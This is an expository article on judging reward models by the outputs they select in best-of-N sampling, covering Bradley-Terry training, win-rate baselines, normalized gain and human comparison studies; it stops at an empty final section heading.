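# How reward models are judged by the outputs they select: win rates and agreement with human preferences

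## Reward models and the task of picking the best candidate

A reward model, nearly always an adapted language model, takes a prompt and an output written in reply and returns a score meant to track how good people would find the output. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat models. People compare outputs, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and an optimizer adjusts the chat model so that its outputs score higher. The model that writes the outputs is called the generator, though papers often call it the policy.

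Reward models can also be used to choose among several outputs that a generator has written for one prompt. Their scores can decide which output a user sees or which one goes into a training set. Researchers measure how well a reward model does this by asking evaluators whether they prefer the output it picked and by checking how often its rankings agree with human ones.

### Training on comparisons

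To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and add a small linear layer that turns the network's last internal state into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, describes a typical case. Its developers added such a layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it on pairs of outputs that people had compared. One pass through the data worked better than several.

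The data are pairs because people often find comparing two outputs easier than scoring each one, and do it more reliably, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A quick way to collect pairs is to have people rank several outputs at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. The labeller need not be a person. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their own reward models on 270,000 pairs that the language model GPT-4o had judged. A reward model trained this way learns to reproduce GPT-4o's choices, which may differ from those people would make.

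Comparisons leave a gap, since the reward model has to return a number and nobody ever supplies the right one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952, fills it. It supposes that every output has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an output is exp(r), where r is its score, this becomes

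P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred to B is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

Training changes the network so that the formula gives high probability to the labellers' choices. For each pair, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred A and 1.31 if the labeller preferred B. The correction is also larger if the labeller preferred B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives its size as one minus the probability of the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A pair that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore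 has almost no further influence.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because the two outputs in a pair always answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the training loss either. An output that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an output that scores 1 on another.

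Skywork, which releases open reward models, has published an example that shows this arbitrariness. Two of its 2024 models score a right and a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem. The model with 27 billion parameters gives the right answer 0.5625 and the wrong one −8.5, while the model with 8 billion gives them 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both order the answers correctly, and the larger model's much lower score for the right answer means nothing. Taken literally, the gaps imply that a judge would prefer the wrong answer about once in 8,600 comparisons according to the larger model, and once in 8.6 billion according to the smaller. Both models learned from roughly 80,000 pairs, which could hardly support the second figure. The formula works well for training, but its probabilities need checking before anyone relies on them.

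*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration and what happens when people use it, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute quantity. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and doubt that a true numerical reward exists in any meaningful sense when people observe only comparisons. If they are right, evaluators have no list of correct scores to grade a reward model against and can only test it on more comparisons.

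### Best-of-N selection on one prompt

Best-of-N selection puts the scores to work without any further training of the generator. The generator samples N outputs for one prompt, which form the candidate pool. The reward model scores each of them separately, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

selected candidate = the output y in the pool with the largest r(prompt, y)

Take an invented case with N = 4, where a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth.

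| Candidate | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Try washing it." | 0.4 |
| 2 | Scrape off the hardened wax, cover the mark with paper, press with a warm iron | 2.1 |
| 3 | The same advice, after three paragraphs on how candles are made | 1.6 |
| 4 | Soak the cloth in cold water until the wax dissolves (it will not) | −0.9 |

The four outputs differ because the generator picks each word with some randomness. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness, and Lambert puts common values for this kind of sampling between 0.7 and 1.0. Without randomness, the generator would normally write the same output four times, so there would be nothing to choose between. Here candidate 2 has the highest score, so the user sees only candidate 2.

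The Bradley-Terry formula turns the reward model's scores into forecasts of human preferences. People should prefer candidate 2 to candidate 3 about 62% of the time, to candidate 1 about 85% of the time and to candidate 4 about 95% of the time. These forecasts could be wrong because they rely only on the model's scores. If most people enjoyed the paragraphs on candle-making, the selection would be a mistake, but the error would not appear in the table.

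Selection also uses less of the score than training does, because it depends only on the order of the candidates' scores. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the choice unchanged. A reward model can therefore be badly overconfident and still select well. For example, doubling the scores in the table would raise the forecast for candidate 2 against candidate 3 from 62% to 73%, but the model would still select candidate 2.

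The method requires generating and scoring N outputs for each prompt. It cannot return an output better than the best one in the pool, which is a reason to use a larger pool. But a larger pool also creates more chances for a flawed score to select a bad output.

### Scores and written verdicts

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which return a number directly. The alternative is to instruct a language model to write an assessment. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The model receives a question with two answers and must write a short explanation, then a final verdict for one answer, the other or a tie. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes ordinary language models that developers only prompt this way from generative reward models, which they train to write judgments before stating a preference.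 Either kind serves as a reward model when it chooses the output, and as an automatic judge when it replaces the human evaluators who assess that choice.

A model that writes text needs an extra step to select an output. Malik and colleagues tried two procedures on sets of four outputs. In one, the language model was given all four together and picked the best. In the other, it rated each output separately from 1 to 10, and the highest rating won. The ratings were coarse, and several outputs in a set often got the same one. The researchers gave half a point when the correct output tied with one other for the top rating and a quarter when all four tied, which is the average score from choosing randomly among the tied outputs. A model that can only compare two outputs at a time needs 15 comparisons for a knockout among 16 candidates, or 120 to compare every pair, while a scalar model needs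 16 scores.

Sources disagree about whether generative or scalar reward models rank outputs better. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower than existing scalar ones on benchmarks. *RRC* (2026), a study of generative reward models in reinforcement learning, reports that they rank outputs significantly better than scalar models. Both may well be right, because *RRC* refers to models trained on the same preference data, while Lambert is describing the field's published models. The gap was small on the leaderboard Malik and colleagues published in 2025. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters led with 84.1, and the best judge model, with 72 billion, scored 82.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that they only prompted, scored 79.5.

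*RRC* found that generative reward models mostly lost their advantage in ranking when their scores were used to train a generator, leaving only a marginal gain. Developers usually take the score from the probability that the model assigns to the word announcing its verdict. When the model reasons at length first, those probabilities often collapse and are then a poor measure of how much better one output is than another.

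### What selection is for

The most straightforward use of best-of-N selection is answering users. Lambert says related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

Developers also use selection to choose training examples, a procedure called rejection sampling. They sample a pool of outputs for each prompt, keep the outputs with the highest scores, and fine-tune the generator on those. According to Lambert, successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Lambert illustrates two rules for choosing which outputs to keep, using five prompts with four outputs each. Keeping the top output for each prompt gives one example per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring outputs overall gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

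The whole-table rule compares scores across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee that those scores are comparable. In Lambert's table, adding 0.6 to all four scores of the fifth prompt would put all four outputs in the top five without changing the Bradley-Terry training loss. Choosing among outputs for the same prompt avoids this problem, which is one reason to test reward models on pools that each answer a single prompt.

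Lambert suggests pairing each such run with a control that picks its training examples at random. If the generator trained on high-scoring outputs does no better than its control, either the reward model or the pool does not provide a useful signal.

The remaining use is to test the reward model itself. Training a generator against a reward model takes a lot of compute, and a developer with dozens of reward models to compare cannot do it for all of them. Having them pick from candidate pools takes much less, because every reward model can choose from the same stored outputs. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt and had 113 reward models choose from them, but ran the full reinforcement learning with only 17. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which studies which pairs are most worth labelling, generated eight candidates for each of 1,000 held-out prompts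 and reused those pools for every method it compared. It used two other reward models as automatic judges to measure how far each selected candidate improved on a random output from the same pool.

Such a test works only if the candidates differ in quality. Malik and colleagues tried several stronger generators, but too many of the 16 outputs were correct for the choice among them to reveal much about the reward model, so they settled on a weaker generator. The result of a selection test therefore depends on the generator as well as the reward model, and a score obtained with one generator may not hold for another.

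### Two families of metric

Two kinds of metrics can be used to evaluate the reward model in the tablecloth example. The first is based on the candidate it selects. Evaluators compare candidate 2 with a baseline output and say which they prefer. The win rate is the share of such comparisons, over many prompts, that the selected candidates win. The second kind measures how well the reward model agrees with existing labels. The reward model scores labeled outputs, and the metric counts how often the better output scores highest. The labels may record which output people preferred or, as in most of *RewardBench 2*, which output is correct. Sriraman and Block use both kinds in their theory, with a win rate for the result of selection and a pairwise error for the reward model.

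In practice, win rates and agreement with human preferences differ mostly in whether a new reward model requires new judgments. A new model will often select different candidates, so evaluators must make new judgments to compute its win rate unless they have already labelled the whole pool. Agreement can be measured for any number of reward models with the same labels. But the labelled outputs may come from generators quite unlike the one the reward model will be used with, and agreement on them is only an indirect measure of the quality of what users receive.

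Developers ultimately care about whether users get better answers and whether a generator trained on the scores improves, rather than about win rates or agreement with human labels themselves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) observes that several earlier evaluations already distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of labels from the performance of the resulting generator. Researchers therefore agree that there is a gap, but they have not settled how well a good win rate, or good agreement with human labels, predicts a reward model's usefulness in selection and in training.

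## Win rate and the choice of baseline

For a prompt drawn at random from the test set, Sriraman and Block define the win rate as

win rate = P(selected candidate is better than baseline) + ½ × P(the two tie)

A reward model's win rate is defined only relative to a particular baseline, and changing the baseline can move the win rate by 20 points or more even when the reward model stays the same.

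When a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 50% means no advantage over the baseline. A selector that picks at random from the generator's outputs scores 50% against another random output, however often the two tie. If evaluators prefer the selected candidate on 40 of 100 prompts, prefer the baseline on 20 and cannot choose on 40, the win rate is 60%. Dropping the ties would raise it to 67%, and counting them as losses would lower it to 40%.

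Computing a win rate requires a way to decide which output is better. In Sriraman and Block's theory, every output has a true quality, so each comparison has one right answer. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) allows for disagreement by using the probability that an evaluator prefers one output to the other. If 70% of evaluators would prefer the selected candidate on a prompt, that prompt contributes 0.7 to the win rate.

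The reward model under test cannot also be the judge. It selects the candidate it scores highest in each pool, so it would give its own selections an excellent win rate even if its scores were meaningless.

Zhang and Ranganath also give a reason to use win rates. They prove that the win rate is the only evaluation of a generator that meets two requirements, except that the preference probabilities may be passed through any increasing function before they are averaged. First, for one prompt, one output and one baseline output, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the output. Second, if the prompts, outputs or baselines are a mixture, the evaluation must be the average over the parts, weighted by how often each occurs. A generator combined with a selector counts as a generator here. The proof does not determine which baseline to use. The averaging requirement also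 rules out grading a selector by its worst few prompts, which a developer worried about rare failures might want to do.

### The percentile reading

If the baseline is a fresh draw, meaning a new output from the same generator, and there are no ties, the win rate equals the selected candidate's expected percentile among the outputs the generator might write for the prompt. Suppose that 70% of those outputs are worse than the selected candidate, which puts it at the 70th percentile. A fresh draw is one of those outputs picked at random, so the candidate beats it with probability 0.7. The win rate averages this probability over prompts and pools, so a win rate of 65% means that the selected candidates sit, on average, at the 65th percentile.

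With ties, the percentile becomes the share of outputs that are worse plus half the share that are equally good. Sriraman and Block prove the result in this form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also prove it, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and call the adjusted percentile the calibrated reward. One of their examples is a generator with three possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. The worst output has an adjusted percentile of 0.15 (nothing below it, plus half of 0.3), the middle one 0.60 and the best one 0.95. The paper gives 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two, but that must be a slip, since the generator would then win 63.5% of comparisons against itself rather than 50%.

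Ranking an output within a large sample also gives a direct estimate of its percentile. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) ranks 960 outputs per prompt by reward score, which is inexpensive. The output ranked k-th from the bottom gets the value k/961, an unbiased estimate of its percentile if there are no ties. Paying people to rank 960 outputs would be too expensive, so in human evaluation the percentile is mainly a way to interpret a win rate from ordinary comparisons.

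A win rate is also a weak measure of absolute quality, because an answer at the 90th percentile of a poor generator's outputs may still be poor.

### Three baselines called "random"

Papers often compare the selected candidate with a "random" output, which can be chosen in at least three ways. It may be a new sample from outside the candidate pool, a random choice from all N candidates (which is sometimes the selected candidate itself), or a random choice from the N − 1 candidates that the reward model did not select.

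The difference is easiest to see by comparing the win rate in each case of a perfect reward model, meaning one that ranks outputs exactly as the evaluators do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, so its win rate is the highest possible. We assume for now that no two outputs tie.

When the baseline is a fresh draw from the same generator, the comparison involves N + 1 outputs, each equally likely to be the best. The selected candidate is the best of the first N, so it loses only when the extra output is better than all of them, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The maximum win rate is therefore N/(N + 1). Beirami and colleagues give the same intuition, that the pool has N chances to contain the best output and the baseline has one, and prove that the win rate cannot exceed this value.

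A baseline drawn at random from all N candidates is the selected candidate itself with probability 1/N. That comparison is a tie and counts as half a win. A perfect reward model wins every other comparison, so the highest possible win rate is (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N), or 1 − 1/(2N). The maximum is 1 when the baseline is drawn only from the rejected candidates, because a perfect model then wins every comparison.

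| Candidates (N) | Fresh draw | Pool pick, selected candidate included | Pick from the rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

With four candidates, a win rate of 80% is therefore perfect against a fresh draw, but against the rejected candidates it means the reward model lost a fifth of its comparisons. Win rates from different set-ups cannot be compared directly, even when both papers describe the baseline as random and use the same N.

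The differences are smaller for a mediocre selector. Suppose a reward model chooses among four candidates, and its choice beats the rejected ones 60% of the time. Against a random pick from the same pool, a quarter of the comparisons are ties, so the win rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 57.5%. Against a fresh draw, the win rate is about 56%. The selected candidate beats 1.8 of its three rivals on average, which puts it at position 2.8 from the bottom. A fresh draw is equally likely to land in any of the five gaps around the four ranked candidates, and on average 2.8 of those gaps lie below the selected one. This last step is exact only if the reward model's mistakes do not depend on how far apart the candidates are. Two competing reward models can easily differ by less than the four-point spread between these baselines.

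Ties lower the ceilings. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator that writes a good output half the time and a bad one half the time. With a huge pool, a perfect selector always returns a good output, but a fresh draw is just as good in half of all comparisons, so the win rate never passes 75%. With four candidates, the ceiling is 72% rather than 80%. The loss is small when the generator rarely repeats itself. If no single output has a probability above 0.001, Beirami and colleagues' bound puts the ceiling for N = 16 at most 0.75 points below 94%. The loss is larger for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", their example of low variety, because most of the pool will be the same answer. Every reward model will have a low win rate on a test set with many such prompts.

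When the outcome is an accuracy or a mean score, a fresh draw and a random pick from the pool give the same baseline on average, because an average member of the pool is as good as an average output of the generator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares the accuracy of the top-scoring output among 16 with that of a random choice from the same 16, and reports an improvement in 26 of 27 settings. Reusing the pool has the advantage that an unusually good or bad set of outputs affects both sides of the comparison. The choice of baseline also makes no difference on average to win rates when every output is either right or wrong, because the win rate is then 50% plus half the difference in accuracy.

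### Baselines from outside the pool

Random baselines measure selection and little else, since both outputs come from the same generator. Other baselines answer other questions.

A win rate against the generator's single default answer, which users would get without best-of-N selection, shows whether the extra computation is worthwhile. However, this win rate also reflects the sampling settings. Candidates must be sampled with some randomness so that they differ, and a developer may use less randomness for the default answer. If the extra randomness makes a typical candidate slightly worse, a random candidate might win only 45% of comparisons with the default answer. A reward model whose selections win 55% would then have contributed ten points, although it appears to have contributed only the five points above 50%.

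With human-written references as the baseline, every generator and reward model is judged against the same texts, which makes results easier to compare over time. The win rate then measures whether the selected outputs match the quality of the references, which depends on who wrote them and how much time they had. Evaluators may also react to differences between human and machine writing, such as length or formatting, that are unrelated to the selection.

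The best-known benchmark with a fixed strong model as baseline is AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which, as Sriraman and Block describe it, the opponent is a model such as GPT-4. The resulting win rate is useful for choosing a complete system, but it mixes the generator's quality with the selector's. Suppose a weak generator's random outputs beat the strong model 10% of the time and its best candidates beat it 20% of the time. A reward model that reaches 18% with this generator has achieved most of the possible improvement. If a better generator raises those two figures to 45% and 65%, a reward model that reaches 47% has a much higher win rate, even though it barely improves on random selection. Sriraman and Block's guarantees for best-of-N extend to other baselines, but they weaken as the baseline's outputs become less typical of the generator.

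The strength of the baseline can change which of two selectors looks better. Suppose one selector always returns a decent output, while the other returns an excellent output half the time and a poor one otherwise. The steady selector wins every comparison against a baseline slightly worse than decent and loses every comparison against one slightly better, while the erratic selector wins half its comparisons against either. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best possible generator is the same for every baseline. Their result does not establish that two imperfect selectors will rank in the same order against every baseline.

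The last common baseline is another reward model's selection from the same pool. Because the candidates are identical, only the difference between the two reward models affects the result. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard reward model with two others. One was trained with the paper's own method, HAF, which also trains the network's text predictions. The other took its scores from the word probabilities of a generator trained directly on preference pairs. All three picked from the same eight outputs by the open model Mistral, or from the same four by the smaller Phi-2, whose outputs were more alike. GPT-4-turbo then ranked the selections, and HAF's came first most often.

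Two reward models often choose the same output, and each such case is a tie. If ties count as half a win, a model that agrees with the baseline on 60% of prompts and wins 70% of the rest has an overall win rate of 58%. Reporting the rate of agreement alongside the win rate is helpful because 58% could also mean that the two models never agree and one wins slightly more often across all prompts.

Beating a rival also doesn't show that a reward model is good. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo rank all eight outputs in each pool. With Mistral, HAF selected the top-ranked output in 18.2% of pools, compared with 16.0% for the standard reward model and 12.8% for the third model. Random choice would select it in 12.5%. HAF won the comparison, but its rate was much closer to that of random choice than to 100%.

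Whichever outside baseline a developer chooses, it helps to also compare a random candidate from the pool against it. The selected candidate's win rate minus the random candidate's is the improvement due to the reward model.

### Gain as a share of what was possible

That difference still depends on the pool, since no reward model can gain much from candidates that are nearly alike. A common remedy is to divide it by the gain an oracle selector would have achieved:

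normalized gain = (selected − random) / (oracle − random)

Each term is an average quality over the test prompts. A value of 0 means the selection is no better than random choice, and 1 means it is perfect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this quantity "recovery" and measures it for GPT-5, which gave each candidate response a separate score from 0 to 100. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models, with four candidates per prompt and a stored quality label for each candidate. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

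*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same ratio for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the generator solves a problem with probability q, the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.3 on every problem and four candidates, random choice is right 30% of the time and an oracle 76% of the time, so a system that is right 53% of the time has achieved half the possible gain. But if the generator solves half of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the others, random choice is still right 30% of the time, while the oracle is right only 49% of the time. If the oracle's lead over random choice is large and the normalized gain is low, the selector is the bottleneck. If the normalized gain is already high, further progress requires a generator that writes correct answers more often.

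Low values seem to be common when a reward model is used on a task unlike its training data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested four general-purpose reward models on writing for individual users, measuring output quality by word overlap with a reference text. Explainable recommendation was the only task on which a larger pool of candidate outputs helped any of the models, and the best model achieved at most 23% of the possible gain there.

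The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on how easy the candidates in the pool are to tell apart. In another of Landesberg's tests, recovery was 61.2% when GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of outputs directly and 21.1% when it scored the same outputs separately. The comparison between the two methods is fair because the pairs were identical, but 500 of them set an ordinary output against a deliberately unhelpful one, and these easy pairs inflate the 61.2%.

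A more serious problem is noise in the oracle. If an evaluator approves or rejects each of four equally good candidates by coin toss, a random choice is approved 50% of the time. An "oracle" that uses those verdicts to pick an approved candidate succeeds 94% of the time. A reward model measured against that oracle would appear to have missed a gain of 44 points, all of it due to noise in the verdicts.

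*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) studies models that propose actions for robots. Picking whichever action turned out best in a single trial raised the success rate from 46.1% to 58.3%, but most of that apparent gain was luck in how the trial continued. The paper recommends choosing the best candidate on one set of trials and measuring it on another, which takes only one extra trial per candidate. For text, one group of evaluators could pick the best candidate and another group could judge it.

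*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the study of which pairs to label, avoids the oracle altogether. To compare its own method with a rival, it reports

relative improvement = 100 × (own − rival) / (rival − random)

The first two terms are the average scores that an automatic judge gives to the outputs the two reward models select, and the third is the average score of all eight candidates in the pool. If random choice scores 2.0, the rival 3.0 and the new method 3.2, the relative improvement is 20%, because the new method's gain over random choice is a fifth larger than the rival's. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* found positive results against all five rivals with both judges, though some confidence intervals included zero.

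This measure suits reward-model judges because the arbitrary constant in their scores on each prompt cancels out when every term refers to the same pool. But it can mislead when the denominator is small or negative. If the rival scores 2.1 instead of 3.0 and the new method scores 2.3, the same lead of 0.2 becomes an improvement of 200%. If the rival does worse than random choice, the denominator is negative, so a method that beats the rival gets a negative number.

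Normalizing also repairs most of the confusion among the three random baselines. The reward model from the earlier example, choosing among four candidates, had win rates of about 56%, 57.5% and 60%. Subtract 50% from each and divide by the distance from 50% to the matching ceiling:

- fresh draw: 6 / 30 = 20%
- pool pick: 7.5 / 37.5 = 20%
- rejected candidates: 10 / 50 = 20%

A reader who knows N and the type of baseline can therefore put two papers' win rates on a common scale if ties are rare. Results for different values of N are still not equivalent, because achieving 20% of the possible gain among 16 candidates is a different task from achieving it among four.

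### Narrow wins and reversed rankings

A win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. In an example from Landesberg, a pool's four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a reward model selects the second. That candidate beats two of the three rejected candidates, for a win rate of 67%. Against a random pick from the whole pool, with a tie counted as half a win, its win rate is 62.5%. But it wins by only 0.01 and 0.02, and loses by 0.20. The average quality of the pool is about 0.74, so a random candidate would have been better for the user on average. The normalized gain is −27%.

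Disagreement among evaluators reduces the problem. When two outputs are nearly equal, evaluators will split between them, and the win rate over many evaluators will be close to 50% rather than 100%. For example, if 55% of evaluators prefer the selected candidate on nine prompts and only 5% prefer it on a tenth, a majority vote on each prompt gives a win rate of 90%, while averaging the individual votes gives 50%.

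Zhang and Ranganath's increasing function can also convert each probability to its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement. This gives lopsided preferences even more weight, and the average over these ten prompts becomes negative. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this version equals the average difference in reward. Their theorem gives no reason to prefer one version to another, so the evaluator must judge how much a wide margin should count.

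Sriraman and Block doubt that outputs have a true numerical reward, so they would regard it as a strength that win rate ignores how much better one output is than another, since nobody measured that gap. This argument is persuasive for matters of taste, but less so when the gap has an independent meaning, such as a difference in the number of errors between two medical answers.

The other limit concerns the ranking of selectors. Consider two selectors on three prompts, with their choices described by percentile among the generator's outputs.

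| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Win rate against a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Selector B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 55% |

Selector A's win rate against random outputs is ten points higher than B's, but B wins on two prompts out of three when evaluators compare the two selections directly. Both results are correct, because the win rate against random outputs reflects how high in the distribution A's first choice lies, while the direct comparison counts that choice as a single win.

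Direct comparisons between selectors can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose selectors A, B and C pick outputs at percentiles 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first prompt, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 on the second, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 on the third. A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, yet all three have a win rate of 50% against a fresh draw. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such a cycle among outputs for one prompt, but not among selectors whose results are averaged over several prompts.

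A developer deciding whether to replace one reward model with another will probably want to compare the two directly, because this estimates how many prompts would get a better answer after the change. A common random baseline is safer for ranking a dozen reward models, because it gives each one a single score, and ranking by score cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

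## Measuring win rate with human evaluators

When people judge the outputs, the win rate depends on how the outputs appear on screen, what the evaluators look for and how often they make mistakes, as well as on the reward model and the baseline.

### Running a comparison study

The prompts should resemble those the system will receive from users, and none should come from the reward model's training data. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. They used separate sets of questions to train the generator by imitation, train the reward model and run reinforcement learning, and they tested on held-out questions.

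For each prompt, the developer samples a pool of candidates, has the reward model select one, and obtains a baseline output for comparison. If the baseline is a fresh sample from the generator, it should be drawn at the same temperature as the pool. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled candidates at a temperature of 0.7 but found that very low temperatures gave better summaries, so a temperature-zero baseline would have put the reward model at a disadvantage.

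Evaluators then see the two outputs side by side, in an order randomized for each prompt, with no sign of which one the reward model selected. Suppose evaluators cannot decide on half of the prompts, and on those they pick the left-hand output 60% of the time. Always placing the selected candidate on the left would raise its win rate by five percentage points. Random order removes this bias and leaves only a little extra noise.

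Hiding from evaluators which system produced an output is easy when both outputs come from one generator and much harder otherwise. When Nakano and colleagues compared their system's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they removed the citations, which would have identified the system's answers. The answers still differed in style. Some of the Reddit answers also contained links that evaluators were told not to follow, which may have made those answers less likely to be preferred.

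Length can affect the win rate even with a single generator, because both the reward model and the evaluators may favour longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred summary from which two systems wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. For generators trained with human feedback, this correction lowered the win rate against human-written summaries by about five points. The same correction could be applied to selected candidates.

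Instructions range from a few lines to a long procedure. The summary labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, because ambiguities are easier to notice before reading the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. In Nakano and colleagues' main procedure, evaluators rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Evaluators only had to check whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable source behind it, which is less subjective than researching the facts themselves.

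Detailed instructions make evaluators' verdicts more consistent, but the verdicts may then reflect the researchers' criteria more than those of ordinary users. For the comparison with Reddit answers, the same team therefore hired new contractors and gave them a short page of instructions for judging which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the questioner more.

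Studies also differ in how they handle ties. Nakano and colleagues offered five options, from "A much better" to "B much better" with "Equally good" in the middle, and counted a tie as half a win. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) allowed no ties when people checked the labels in *RMB*, their benchmark for reward models. An evaluator with no preference who must choose will pick more or less at random. These forced choices don't change the win rate on average, but they add variation that recorded ties would avoid.

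*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used three human raters per item to compare generators trained in three different ways. The same procedure would work equally well for outputs selected by a reward model. The raters saw the outputs in shuffled order, without the systems' names. Each rater scored every output from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The researchers averaged the scores and took a majority vote on the choices. No system won on about a fifth of the summaries and a third of the dialogues, so the treatment of these undecided items could easily have changed the main results.

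Evaluators also need checking. Stiennon and colleagues put new labellers through paid training and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. To measure agreement, they took 10–20% of each labeller's comparisons from a shared set. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from one unchanging generator and human-written ones. The generator's win rate stayed roughly constant over the months, whereas a drift would probably have meant that the labellers' standards were changing.

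A few people can provide much of a study's data even when many take part. Nakano and colleagues collected their data from 56 contractors, five of whom provided about half of it. With a thousand verdicts from five people, researchers can estimate precisely what those five prefer, but their estimate of what users prefer is much less certain.

### Judging only the selected candidates

In the simplest design, evaluators see only the selected candidate and the baseline. This takes one comparison per prompt, but testing another reward model requires mostly new judgments.

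Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection as an easier alternative to reinforcement learning, with pools of up to 512 summaries in the data they labelled. They also had people judge summaries selected by different scores, including ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. As the pool grew, the quality of ROUGE's selections peaked earlier, and at a substantially lower level, than the quality of the reward models' selections. A score that seems like a reasonable measure of quality can therefore still be poor at selecting outputs.

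Nakano and colleagues reported several win rates for one 175-billion-parameter system, which generated 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model of the same size scored highest.

| Baseline | Win rate of the best-of-64 answer |
|---|---|
| The same generator without selection | 68% |
| Answers written by people using the same browser | 56% |
| Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Only the first row measures the effect of selection alone. The generator trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model won 58% of its comparisons with the original, so selection made better use of the reward model than training did. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that the system can visit many more websites in 64 attempts. Also, the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the original generator and from selection, which may have made it harder for selection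 to exploit its errors.

The 68% win rate is well below the 98.5% maximum for selecting one of 64 candidates and comparing it with a fresh draw. Part of the gap comes from the evaluators' inconsistency, which considerably lowers the achievable maximum.

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected over half a million human comparisons of generated images through an app. Users wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The researchers trained a reward model, PickScore, on these choices. In human evaluations, images selected by PickScore won 71.4% of comparisons with images from the generator alone. They won 71.3% of comparisons with images selected by CLIP-H, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and 85.1% with images selected by a predictor of aesthetic quality.

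The first two figures are almost the same, which suggests that selecting with CLIP-H gained little or nothing over no selection. The third suggests that selecting with the aesthetics predictor was worse than no selection. If the Bradley-Terry model held for these averages, people would prefer the unaided generator's image to the aesthetics predictor's selection about 70% of the time. Averages over prompts need not follow that model, so only a direct comparison could confirm this. Even so, these results are a good reason to include an unselected baseline.

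### Grading the whole pool once

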